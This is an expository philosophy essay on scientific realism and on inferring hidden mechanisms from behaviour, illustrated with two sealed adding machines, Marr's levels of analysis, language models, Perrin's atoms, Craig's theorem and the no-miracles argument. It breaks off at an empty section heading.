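# Inferring unobserved mechanisms: scientific realism and the internal computation of AI systems

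## What does it mean to infer a mechanism from behaviour?

Scientific realism is the view that a well-supported theory gives good reason to believe in the unobservable things it describes. Philosophers call something unobservable if people cannot perceive it with their unaided senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* (2011) contrasts planets and platypuses, which people can see, with proteins and protons, which they cannot. The dispute over realism extends well beyond physics, because scientists in many fields explain observed patterns by something unobserved that produces them.

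A regularity is a stable pattern in what people observe, and a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce the regularity. One regularity is that the Earth keeps some of the heat it receives from the sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes the mechanism: sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation before it can escape. Someone who knew only the regularity could predict that next year will be about as warm as this one, but knowing the mechanism would also let them work out what more carbon dioxide will do.

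Realists hold that the best theories give true, or approximately true, accounts of both observable and unobservable things. Instrumentalists treat theories as tools for predicting observations. The later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* explains that, in the traditional version of this view, the word "electron" has no meaning of its own and might just stand for a white streak in a cloud chamber. Agnostics suspend judgement about the unobservable things. The best-known agnostic position is Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that claims about electrons are true or false, but that a scientist can accept a theory while believing only its claims about observable things. The disagreement is as old as modern science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, Cardinal Bellarmine took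 Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy as a useful instrument, while Galileo held that the planets really orbit the sun.

Inferring a mechanism from behaviour means reasoning from what a system does to the parts and steps that make it do so. For a computer system, the behavioural evidence consists of its outputs for various inputs, its timing, its errors and any reports it gives about itself. The inference has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence, where engineers build systems that do arithmetic, write programs and answer questions using procedures that no engineer wrote down.

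### Two adding machines

Imagine two sealed machines. Each has a keypad for entering two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a display for their sum.

The table machine stores 10,000 answers, one for each of the 100 × 100 possible pairs. When someone enters 47 and 38, it retrieves the answer in the row for 47 and the column for 38, and displays 85. A system that stores an output for each input and retrieves it without further calculation is a look-up table.

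The column machine stores 200 facts, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 (10 × 10 × 2). Each fact gives a digit to write down and a carry to pass to the left. For 47 + 38, the machine starts with the units, where 7, 8 and a carry of 0 give the digit 5 and a carry of 1. It then uses the same facts for the tens, where 4, 3 and a carry of 1 give the digit 8 and a carry of 0. The display shows 85. If a carry of 1 is left over at the end, as in 76 + 58, the machine writes it in front and shows 134. The column machine also looks things up, but it produces an intermediate result, the carry, and uses it in the next step, whereas nothing inside the table machine corresponds to the carry.

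The machines display the same sum for each of the 10,000 pairs, so an observer who records only those sums cannot tell which machine is which, even by testing every pair repeatedly and in any order.

Larger numbers might help distinguish the two machines. Suppose that both keypads accept a third digit and that someone enters 347 and 238. A column machine that keeps going until the digits run out repeats its routine once more, without new facts. The table machine has no entry for this pair, and its builder would have to store a million answers to cover every pair up to 999. A correct answer therefore rules out the table of 10,000 but not a table of a million. A wrong answer would not prove that the machine uses a table, since a column machine built to stop after two columns would also fail.

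Timing is another clue. A table machine that reaches every entry equally fast takes the same time for every sum. A column machine takes longer when there are more columns and, if carrying takes time, longer for 14 + 9 than for 11 + 12, although both come to 23. But these predictions depend on assumptions about the hardware. An engineer could add delays to the table machine that copy the column machine's timing, or make both machines give every answer one second after receiving the sum.

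Damage reveals more about the mechanism. If a fault makes one stored entry in the table machine give a result one too high, one sum out of 10,000 goes wrong. If the same fault hits the column machine's entry for 7, 8 and no carry, it affects every sum whose first number ends in 7 and whose second ends in 8, which makes 100 sums. It also affects every sum with 7 and 8 in the tens place and no carry from the units. That adds 55 more errors, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits add up to nine or less. The 155 errors follow an obvious pattern, with a 7 in the first number lined up with an 8 in the second: 47 + 38 gives 86, and 71 + 82 gives 163. A table machine could produce exactly the same list, but only if 155 separate entries had failed in the same pattern that one fault produces in a column machine.

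Some differences between mechanisms don't affect any of these observations. If two column machines run at the same speed and break down in the same ways, an observer can't tell from the display that one uses gears and the other transistors. A large enough lookup table with the right delays can also match any finite record of questions, answers and times. An observer who concludes from the 155 errors that the device is a column machine is therefore relying on a reluctance to believe in 155 coincidences, as well as on fit with the record.

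Suppose the observer draws that conclusion without opening the case. A realist will believe that a carry probably exists inside the machine. An instrumentalist will use the column description to predict the next error and will treat talk of a carry as only a means of making such predictions. An agnostic will trust the same predictions but form no opinion about whether the carry exists. Opening the case would settle this disagreement, which is one reason philosophers have argued more about unobservable things such as protons than about calculators.

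Psychologists face this puzzle in practice, because they cannot inspect a person's mechanism as easily as a machine's. Goettfried and Zamarian (2025), in *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, distinguish arithmetic facts that people recall, such as 2 × 3, from procedures that they carry out, as for 36 × 58. *Word problems*, a review of research on arithmetic exercises in words, reports that people take longer and make more mistakes on 14 + 9, which requires a carry, than on 11 + 12. This seems to fit the column machine. Yet *Categorical and continuous*, a brain-imaging study of the same effect, cites evidence that 17 + 39 is harder than 24 + 37, although both require a carry. A column machine that retrieved each of its 200 facts equally fast would show no such difference, so people who add in columns are not doing it that way.

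Decades of timing evidence have not settled whether adults work out very small sums by a procedure such as counting or retrieve the answers from memory. In 1972 Groen and Parkman found that first-graders' answers slowed by about 410 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number, as if the children were counting up from the larger one. Adults slowed by only 20 milliseconds per unit, which Groen and Parkman judged too fast for counting, so they concluded that adults usually retrieve the answer. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, timed 91 adults on sums of numbers from 1 to 4, found that answers slowed steadily as either number grew, and argued that adults use a very fast procedure. Defenders of retrieval attribute the slowing to weaker or competing memories. Brain damage gives firmer evidence, as damage did with the machines. *The componential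 nature of arithmetical cognition* reports that some patients lose arithmetic facts but keep the procedures, and others show the reverse. This suggests that people have both, though it does not settle which one a healthy adult uses for 2 + 3.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), used a supermarket cash register to separate three questions about any machine that processes information.

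The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds. Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes with them. The implementation level concerns what physical parts carry out those steps. Marr observed that a child who adds from right to left and carries a digit may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, though the two are physically very different.

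The table machine and the column machine compute the same function by different algorithms. Two column machines, one built from gears and one from transistors, use the same algorithm but differ in implementation. Changing how numbers are represented can also change the algorithm. A machine that converts its inputs to binary needs only eight stored facts for the addition itself, but it must work through as many as seven columns. It carries twice when adding 3 and 1, while the decimal machine does not carry at all. Sufficiently precise timing measurements might reveal the difference.

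Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, so an answer at one leaves a wide choice at the others. He also thought behaviour could narrow the choice of algorithm, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when experimenters push them to their limits. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes. They later decided, mainly because of experiments on what people see, that the brain does not use it, and they found better support for a second algorithm. Their account of what the brain had to compute did not change.

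Marr's labels can mislead because internal computation, meaning the intermediate states and steps that lead from input to output, belongs to his algorithmic level. His computational level concerns the mapping from input to output and the reasons for it. A researcher who asks how a neural network computes something usually wants an answer at the algorithmic level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, avoids a similar clash of terms by calling Marr's computational level "behavioural".

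### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many rounds of simple arithmetic. It consists of units arranged in layers. In the simplest design, each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as turning negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which serves as an input to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

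The weights start as random numbers. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this for a vast number of examples. The engineers choose the arrangement of layers, the examples and the measure of error, but not the algorithm that the network ends up with.

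A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Some of the network's layers combine activations from different positions in the text. Developers first train the model on large collections of writing, then usually train it further, for example on conversations or on problems with answers that a computer can check.

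Suppose the text so far is "47 + 38 =". A good model gives a high probability to 85. Training favours weights that produce this answer, whether they store memorised sums, carry a one from the units to the tens, or use a method not taught in schools.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to these models. What the network learns to do is well understood because people wrote the training objective, but the algorithm it uses is obscure. Many companies keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can study only behaviour, much as psychologists did before they could record from the brain. Those who have the weights can read every one of them, but a list of billions of numbers is still far from a description of an algorithm.

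### Capability, algorithm and understanding

In arguments about language models, people often conflate three claims: that a model can do something, that it uses a particular algorithm to do it, and that it has beliefs or understanding.

A capability claim is about performance under stated conditions. Both adding machines can add numbers up to 99, and anyone can check this from the display. Such claims are harder to test for language models. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, how many letters a list contained. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, so a tester's conclusion about whether GPT-4 "could count to thirty" depends on which lists they use. Ku and colleagues use a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance,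 which also varies with factors like the wording of a question.

The same figures are also relevant to the algorithm. A procedure that counted letters one at a time would be at least as accurate with 29 letters as with 30. GPT-4 was less accurate with 29, as McCoy and colleagues had expected from its training objective, since the number 30 is more common in writing. The result is evidence against a simple counting procedure, but it does not identify what GPT-4 did instead.

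Success is weaker evidence about algorithms than such lopsided failure, because different algorithms can succeed at the same task. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that psychologists can no longer rely so heavily on human behaviour as evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols according to rules, because neural networks now behave in similar ways. A symbolic description may still be right at Marr's computational level, which describes the problem that the mind solves.

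An inference from behaviour to mechanism has to support the claim about algorithms. In one version of that claim, which Yetman (2025) sets out in *Representation in large language models*, either representations at least partly drive the behaviour of language models, or memorisation and table look-up drive all of it. A representation is, roughly, an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. The carry in the column machine is a small example. It records that the units came to ten or more, and the machine uses it for that reason when it adds the tens.

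Finding a carry inside the column machine would give us no reason to say that the machine understands addition or believes that 47 and 38 make 85. Those claims need a further argument about what belief and understanding are. Yetman takes no position on whether a language model's representations amount to beliefs, concepts or knowledge, but does think that a model that worked by look-up alone would be a poorer candidate for having a mind. If that is right, both sides of the public debate have drawn their conclusions too quickly. Optimists infer cognitive abilities directly from a model's success. Pessimists reply that no amount of success could show that a model has such abilities, often because they think it is little more than an elaborate look-up table. But that is a claim about the model's algorithm, and it needs evidence as much as the optimists' conclusion does.

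## Does explaining a regularity require a mechanism behind it?

One argument for positing unobservable structure starts from what an explanation is. A person who asks why a pattern recurs already knows that it does, so repeating the pattern will not help. The natural answer describes whatever brings the pattern about, and in science this is often something that nobody can see. Step by step, the argument is:

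1. A regularity does not explain itself.
2. To explain a regularity is to say what produces it.
3. What produces it is often unobservable.
4. Therefore, explaining regularities often requires positing unobservable structure.

The conclusion concerns what scientists have to posit. Whether a good explanation is also evidence that the posited structure exists is a separate question.

Few people think a regularity explains itself. If a sealed adding machine shows 85 whenever someone enters 47 and 38, saying that it always does so doesn't explain why. But some regularities might have no explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether explaining a regularity means saying what produces it.

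### Generative mechanisms

Rom Harré, in *The Principles of Scientific Thinking* (1970), opposed the view, usually traced to David Hume, that a cause is just a kind of event that regularly comes before another. He held that scientists go beyond such sequences by describing generative mechanisms, the structures that produce them. They first imagine a mechanism, often modelled on something familiar, and then try to find out whether it exists. The discovery of blood circulation fits this account. In 1628 William Harvey argued, partly from the amount of blood the heart pumps, that blood must pass from the arteries to the veins by routes he could not see. Marcello Malpighi saw these routes, the capillaries, through a microscope in 1661.

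In *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), Roy Bhaskar, who studied under Harré, argued for generative mechanisms from the way scientists do experiments. He starts from the fact that experimenters go to great trouble to produce regularities that rarely occur elsewhere. For instance, a coin and a feather fall side by side in a tube with the air pumped out, but almost never outdoors. The pump creates a closed system, in which one influence acts alone. Outside the laboratory, most systems are open, meaning that many influences act at once.

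Scientists use what they learn from objects falling in a tube emptied of air to work out how leaves and raindrops fall outdoors. This would be hard to explain if a law of nature were only a constant conjunction, a pattern in which one kind of event always follows another. The law of falling would then hold in the tube and fail outdoors, and whoever built the tube would have made the law true. Bhaskar concludes that the law describes a mechanism, which keeps acting even when other influences hide its usual effect. In an interview with Buch-Hansen (2005), he said that people who fail to appreciate this "don't really understand what experiments are trying to do".

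Someone who prefers laws to mechanisms can accept much of this. Newton's second law relates a body's acceleration to the total force on it, and it holds for the feather in the garden as well as in the tube. Only the simpler pattern, that everything falls equally fast, fails outdoors. The experiment therefore shows that laws are more than patterns of observable events, but it doesn't show that every law has a mechanism with parts behind it.

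Duindam (2017) quotes Bhaskar's claim that, "given that science occurs", some generative mechanisms must exist. Duindam also quotes the philosopher Stephen Clarke, who takes this to mean that we must suppose the world has an order of its own if scientific explanation is to be intelligible. The form of this argument is also a problem, because a supposition can make sense of a practice and still be false. Bhaskar could reply that the practice works, but he did not want to base his realism on success. *Scientific Realism/Anti-Realism Debate* (2025), a study of his position, distinguishes him from realists who infer that a theory is approximately true because it succeeds. Even if his argument is sound, it shows only that some mechanisms exist, which an observer of the sealed adding machine already knew, and it doesn't identify the one inside.

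Later mechanists paid closer attention to how biologists explain particular phenomena. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", which run from a set-up to a finish. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting and binding are activities. A description that omitted the drifting would not explain how the release led to the binding. Machamer and colleagues see little use for universal laws in such explanations. They point out that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, but biologists can still say how a protein would differ if a single DNA base were different.

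However, they do not claim that every explanation describes a mechanism, and they limit their account to neurobiology and molecular biology. This caution is reasonable because the parts of a mechanism also behave regularly, so if every regularity needed a mechanism, the explanations would never end. Stuart Glennan, whose rival definition they discuss, thought that every causal law rests on a lower-level mechanism except the fundamental laws of physics. If he is right, the most basic regularities have either no explanation or one that does not describe a mechanism.

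### Perrin and the common cause

Some nineteenth-century physicists wanted to give up the search for hidden causes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem were among those who blamed this search for the disorder in physics. They preferred theories like thermodynamics, which organise phenomena mathematically without describing what lies underneath. Atoms were easy to criticise because the evidence about them seemed to conflict. The light that gases give off suggested that atoms vibrate, but measurements of how gases absorb heat suggested that they are rigid. Experiments by the French physicist Jean Perrin later persuaded most physicists that atoms are real.

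Perrin wanted to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. One method used tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, suspended in water. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them. Perrin reasoned that the grains should thin out in the same way, but over a much shorter distance because they are heavier. The density of oxygen at 0°C would halve about every 5 kilometres of height. In one of his suspensions, the number of grains roughly halved every 30 micrometres. The first distance is about 170 million times the second, so a grain, allowing for buoyancy, weighs roughly 170 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Perrin worked out the weight of a grain from its size and density, which gave him the weight of a molecule and so the number of molecules in 32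 grams.

In his book *Atoms* (1913), Perrin listed thirteen estimates from different phenomena, including these:

| Phenomenon | Estimate of Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Numbers of grains at different heights in a liquid | 68.3 |
| Distances that grains wander in a liquid | 68.8 |
| Radiation from a hot black body | 64 |
| Helium produced by radium | 64 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 75 |

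The modern value is 60.2. Wesley Salmon, in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), used agreement of this kind to argue that atoms are real. He relied on Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause.

Reichenbach's example was a group of actors who fall ill at the same time, presumably because they ate the same bad food. Suppose a theatre canteen serves bad food on one night in a hundred. On those nights, each of two actors falls ill with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and neither is ever ill otherwise. Each is therefore ill on 0.8% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 0.0064% of nights, but both are ill on 0.64%, a hundred times as often. The correlation disappears when we consider only the nights with bad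 food. Both actors are ill on 64% of those nights, the product of 0.8 and 0.8, so the bad food "screens off" one illness from the other.

Salmon thought Perrin's results called for the same treatment. The movement of resin grains in water has no effect on the helium that radium produces. If matter were not made of molecules, it would be an astonishing coincidence for such different experiments to give nearly the same value for Avogadro's number.

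The comparison with the actors is imperfect, because bad food is an event that affects both of them, while the experiments that measure Avogadro's number share a kind of structure rather than an event. A more practical worry about arguments from agreement, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that scientists often design or adjust one technique to reproduce the results of another. This would make the agreement less surprising, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for all of Perrin's list. Someone who rejects molecules can still report that certain ratios of measurable quantities come out nearly equal, but that leaves the agreement unexplained. This is why Perrin's case is the most persuasive one for the view that explanation needs unobservable structure. According to the encyclopedia, van Fraassen replies that a scientist may accept such an explanation without taking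 it to be true.

### Explanation by laws

The logical empiricist Carl Hempel thought that an explanation need not describe the mechanism that produces what it explains. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), he treats an explanation as an argument whose premises state general laws and particular circumstances, and whose conclusion states what is to be explained. An astronomer can explain where Mars is tonight by deducing its position from Newton's laws and the earlier positions and momenta of the bodies in the solar system. Laws can also explain regularities. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, for example, follow approximately from Newton's if one neglects the pull of the planets on one another. Neither explanation requires a mechanism by which masses attract, and Newton declined to propose one.

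When scientists have only a statistical law, the premises of an explanation make its conclusion probable. In Hempel's example, a child who has never had measles has a 0.92 probability of catching it after exposure, and this helps explain why Johnny caught it from his sister.

This covering-law view has trouble accounting for the direction of explanation. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the position of the sun, and the deduction explains the shadow. We can also deduce the pole's height from its shadow and the sun's position, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. Hempel holds that explanations and predictions have the same logical form, so the form alone cannot distinguish these cases. The obvious remedy is to require explanations to cite causes. This partly restores the idea that explaining something means saying what produces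 it. But it does not support positing hidden structure, since the pole, the sun and the shadow are all observable.

The adding machines show more clearly what a law can leave out. Suppose "this machine displays the sum of any two numbers up to 99" counts as a law. Together with the fact that someone entered 47 and 38, it implies that the display will show 85, for both the table machine and the column machine. This explanation doesn't require a carry, but we need the carry to explain why a single fault has made 155 sums wrong, because the law about sums is now false and the pattern of errors depends on how the column machine works.

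### The theoretician's dilemma and Craig's theorem

Hempel thought laws should not be limited to observable things. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is false of some heavy woods and hollow iron balls. A better law uses specific gravity, which is a body's weight divided by its volume. A solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's, whatever the two are made of. As an illustration, Hempel treats "specific gravity" as a theoretical term, meaning one for something we cannot observe directly, although we could replace it with "weight divided by volume" without losing anything.

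Hempel asked whether science could do without all theoretical terms, and posed a dilemma that makes them seem unnecessary. If theoretical terms fail to connect some observations with others, science does not need them. If they succeed, a law that connects the observations directly could replace them.

A theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953 supports the second half of the dilemma. In *Wissenschaftslogik*, Friedman credits Hempel with bringing it into the philosophy of science. The theorem applies to any theory that is stated in a formal language and whose consequences a computer could list one by one. For every such theory, there is another that contains no theoretical terms but has exactly the same observational consequences, meaning those stated only in observational terms.

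Taking all those consequences as the axioms of the new theory may not work, because there must be a mechanical test for whether a given sentence is an axiom. A computer can work through the proofs in the original theory and list each observational consequence as it turns up. But if a sentence has not turned up yet, there may be no way to tell whether it ever will.

Craig's solution, as Ketland explains in *Craig's Theorem*, is to mark each sentence's place in the list by repeating the sentence that many times. The first consequence becomes an axiom as it stands, the second becomes an axiom in which the sentence occurs twice, joined by "and", and so on. If the third consequence is "ice floats on water", the third axiom is "ice floats on water and ice floats on water and ice floats on water". To test whether a sentence is an axiom, the computer counts the repetitions, runs the list as far as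 that place and checks whether the sentences match. Since repeating a sentence adds nothing to its content, the new axioms have the same observational consequences as the old theory.

These axioms would be impractical for doing science because there are infinitely many of them, and producing them requires the original theory, whose proofs generate the list. Hartry Field, whom Ketland quotes, calls the procedure "bizarre trickery" because it does not explain phenomena by a few basic principles. The new theory gives the same answers as the old one but lacks the principles that connect them, much as the table machine gives the same answers as the column machine but lacks the carry. The thesis *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* examines ten accounts of explanation and concludes that, under every one, Craig's method can fail to preserve a theory's explanatory power.

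A theory can still make claims about unobservable things after its theoretical words are removed. "Red" is clearly an observational term, but it also applies to red blood cells, which are too small to see. Van Fraassen, as an agnostic about unobservable things, might have welcomed Craig's result, but he dismissed the new theory as "a hobbled and hamstrung version" of the original theory's description of everything.

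Hempel answered that theories let us deduce some observations from others and also support inductive inferences, which make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. His example was white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, burns the skin, dissolves in turpentine and catches fire at about 30°C. Suppose that "white phosphorus" is a theoretical term, and that the theory lists these properties without claiming that only white phosphorus has them. Then we cannot deduce from the smell and the burns that the substance will catch fire, and Craig's method gives us no law connecting them. A chemist who notices the smell, the burns and the solubility can still infer that the substance is probably white phosphorus, and so will probably catch fire at about 30°C.

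Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such inductive inferences need the theoretical term. *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* rejects the argument from induction and relies instead on the loss of explanatory power. Hempel himself moved away from the picture of theories that made the dilemma look so pressing, and in 1969 he called it "misleading in several respects" (quoted in Lutz, *On Hempel on Hempel*).

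### Van Fraassen on why-questions and quantum correlations

Van Fraassen denies that science aims at explanation in addition to getting the observable facts right, even if theoretical terms are indispensable for explanation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, whose meaning depends on context. "Why does the display show 85?" may mean why it shows 85 rather than 84, in which case the carry is relevant, or why it shows 85 rather than nothing, in which case the battery is. Context also determines what kind of answer is relevant. An engineer may want to hear about the machine's parts, and a shopkeeper about the two prices that someone entered.

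Van Fraassen used a story to argue that even whether a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, or the reverse, depends on context. In the story, a man builds a tower exactly high enough for its shadow to reach a particular terrace at sunset. Someone who knows this will mention the shadow when asked why the tower is so high. On van Fraassen's account, describing a mechanism is one way to answer a request for an explanation, suitable when people want to know how something works.

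Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limit on what can count as relevant to an explanation. If an astrologer chose a relation between the stars and human lives as the relevant one, the positions of the planets would explain a president's death. Van Fraassen can reply that accepted science, not the questioner, determines which answers to accept as true to the observable facts. That would not rule out the astrologer's answer, because the planets really were in those positions. A mechanist can accept that context determines the question and still insist that, when someone asks which parts produce a regularity, only facts about the parts can make an answer correct.

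Van Fraassen's second objection concerns common causes and uses a result that John Bell proved in 1964. Physicists can send pairs of photons to two distant detectors, one photon to each. Each detector tests for polarisation at one of three angles, 60 degrees apart, and registers "yes" or "no". Whenever both detectors use the same angle, their results agree.

A common cause at the source would have to work like a set of instructions that both photons carry. If it left anything to chance, two photons tested at the same angle would sometimes give different results. The instructions must also cover all three angles, because experimenters can choose the angles after the photons have left. With three instructions and only two possible results, at least two instructions must match. So if the experimenters choose two different angles at random, the results should agree at least a third of the time.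 Quantum mechanics predicts agreement only a quarter of the time, and experiments have matched its predictions.

Van Fraassen infers that science does not have to supply a common cause for every correlation, because physicists accept quantum mechanics without one for the correlations between detectors. His inference can be resisted, because the calculation assumes that the instructions do not depend on the choice of angles and that a measurement at one detector cannot affect the other. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics drops the second assumption and explains the correlations by an influence that acts instantly at any distance. But this is a controversial addition to physics, and a physicist who does without it is not failing at science. The quantum case is still a weak objection to Salmon's use of Perrin, because it shows that some correlations may have no common cause, not that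 Perrin's estimates agree for no reason.

### Mechanistic explanation without realism

Neuroscientists do explain by describing mechanisms. Colombo, Hartmann and van Iersel, in *Models, Mechanisms, and Coherence*, argue that doing so does not commit neuroscientists to realism. Their main case is the action potential, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that nerve cells use to communicate. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. If a disturbance raises it to about −50 millivolts, a feedback process drives it up to about +40, and then it falls back. The process depends on channels in the cell membrane that let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through.

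In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical pulse in a nerve cell with a set of equations, although they did not yet know how the cell's membrane changed to let charged atoms pass. Their model included "activation particles", which, as Colombo and colleagues note, corresponded to nothing real in the membrane. Neuroscientists still use models of this type.

The mechanist Carl Craver denies that Hodgkin and Huxley explained the nerve pulse. He distinguishes a "how-possibly" model, a conjecture about parts that might produce a phenomenon, from a "how-actually" model, which describes the parts that do produce it, and he holds that only the latter explains. Colombo and colleagues reply that scientists can apply this distinction only by looking at the evidence. In practice, a how-actually model is the best-confirmed model available, if the evidence for it is strong enough.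 It may still be false, because there may be an equally good rival that nobody has thought of.

Colombo and colleagues redescribe mechanistic research in terms an antirealist can accept. A realist thinks that neuroscientists discover the parts of the mechanism, find out what each part does and work out how the parts act together. An antirealist thinks they define the parts and activities of a model and adjust them until the model produces the pulse. The model also has to fit the data and cohere with what scientists already accept, so neuroscientists can't posit any parts they like. But Colombo and colleagues cite formal results showing that, under plausible conditions, a more coherent set of beliefs is not necessarily more likely to be true.

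Realists will answer that neuroscientists intervene as well as build models. For instance, they can apply tetrodotoxin, which blocks the flow of sodium and stops the pulse. According to Colombo and colleagues, such experiments are not enough to justify realism, because researchers need background theory to interpret their instruments and judge an intervention partly by how well its result fits with other results. This is a fair warning against treating an intervention as a direct view of the mechanism. But it does not show that interventions provide no evidence for sodium channels, since scientists also need background theory to interpret measurements of observable things.

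Colombo and colleagues also think that realists will struggle to say where a mechanism begins and ends. The action potential involves atoms on both sides of the membrane and has lasting effects on the oxygen in the blood, which neuroscientists usually leave out of the mechanism. Some of the mechanism's causal links with things outside it are as strong as those between its parts, so researchers seem to draw the boundary to suit their interests. A realist can accept this and still believe in the channels, just as a geographer can think a city's limits are conventional without doubting that its houses exist. Colombo and colleagues allow for this position, but ask what the extra belief contributes to the explanation. It may contribute nothing, since the model's results for the pulse are the same whether or not the person using it believes in the channels. But a realist only has to claim that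 the evidence justifies the belief, not that the belief improves the explanation.

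## Does a good explanation justify belief in what cannot be observed?

Realists usually defend belief in unobservable things by inference to the best explanation, which means concluding that a hypothesis is probably true because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. An observer who decides from 155 wrong sums that a sealed adding machine uses a carry reasons this way. The householder in van Fraassen's example does the same when he hears scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, notices that cheese has disappeared, and infers that a mouse has moved in.

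Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, sets out the usual form of the inference: F is a fact, hypothesis H explains F, no available rival explains F as well, and therefore H is true. The inference is invalid because the best available explanation may be false. Musgrave repairs it by adding the premise that it is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of any fact, and concludes only that it is reasonable to believe H, at least tentatively. A householder who infers from noises and missing cheese that there is a mouse can therefore be reasonable even if a loose pipe made the noises and the dog ate the cheese.

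### The no-miracles argument

The no-miracles argument applies this inference to science as a whole. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1963 that if there were no electrons, it would be a cosmic coincidence that laboratory instruments behave just as they would if there were. Hilary Putnam gave the argument its name in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Step by step, it runs:

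1. The best scientific theories make many accurate predictions about observable things.
2. If those theories are approximately true, including what they say about unobservable things, this success is to be expected.
3. No other explanation of the success is as good.
4. Therefore, it is reasonable to believe that those theories are approximately true.

Scientific theories can make remarkably accurate predictions. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) mention quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with matter, which predicts the strength of an electron's magnetism correctly to better than one part in a billion.

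Some of a theory's successes need no explanation. Suppose a scientist guesses that a quantity P varies linearly with a quantity Q. She measures P as 3 when Q is 0 and as 10 when Q is 1, and concludes that P = 7Q + 3. As Musgrave points out, it is no miracle that her formula fits both measurements, because she built it from them. It would be more impressive if the formula also gave the correct value of P when Q is 5. Realists therefore give most weight to novel predictions, which are those the theorist did not use to construct the theory. A favourite example is Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave. In 1818 Siméon Poisson, who rejected the theory, worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disc. He thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.

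Antirealists have offered other explanations of theories' success. Van Fraassen argues that theories undergo selection, as organisms do. Scientists discard the theories that fail, so we should expect the surviving ones to succeed. This explains why scientists have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. Auditions likewise explain why everyone in a choir can sing, but not why any particular member can. P. Kyle Stanford proposed in 2000 that a false theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true theory, whatever that may be. Musgrave objects that this only restates that the predictions are right.

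### Devitt's argument from particular phenomena

Devitt (2020), in *An Ignored Argument for Scientific Realism*, thinks realists have been defending the wrong argument. The no-miracles argument starts from the success of theories' predictions, whereas his "basic argument" starts from the phenomena themselves. For example, a defender of the no-miracles argument would say that so many predictions about viruses come true because viruses exist and are much as virologists describe them. Someone using the basic argument would start with a simpler question, such as why certain people are coughing, and answer that a virus has infected them. Scientists make inferences of this second kind all the time, and Perrin's argument for molecules is one of them. Devitt sees realism as just a cautious summary of the results of such inferences.

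The difference matters because a theory can predict what it does not explain. For example, the claim that everything observable happens as if there were viruses makes the same predictions as virology but explains nothing. Devitt also thinks the no-miracles argument assumes what it should prove. A current theory might succeed because of facts that only some future theory will describe. To rule this out, a realist needs a reason to think that current theories are typically true, and a realist who has that reason no longer needs the argument.

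This complaint also has some force against the basic argument, since an unknown future theory might explain the coughing better. But a virologist can answer with evidence about viruses, such as what happens when researchers filter them out of a sample, while a philosopher who defends science in general has no comparable evidence. Magnus and Callender call arguments about particular things "retail" and arguments about science as a whole "wholesale", and they too think only the retail arguments are worth having.

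### Accepting a theory without believing it

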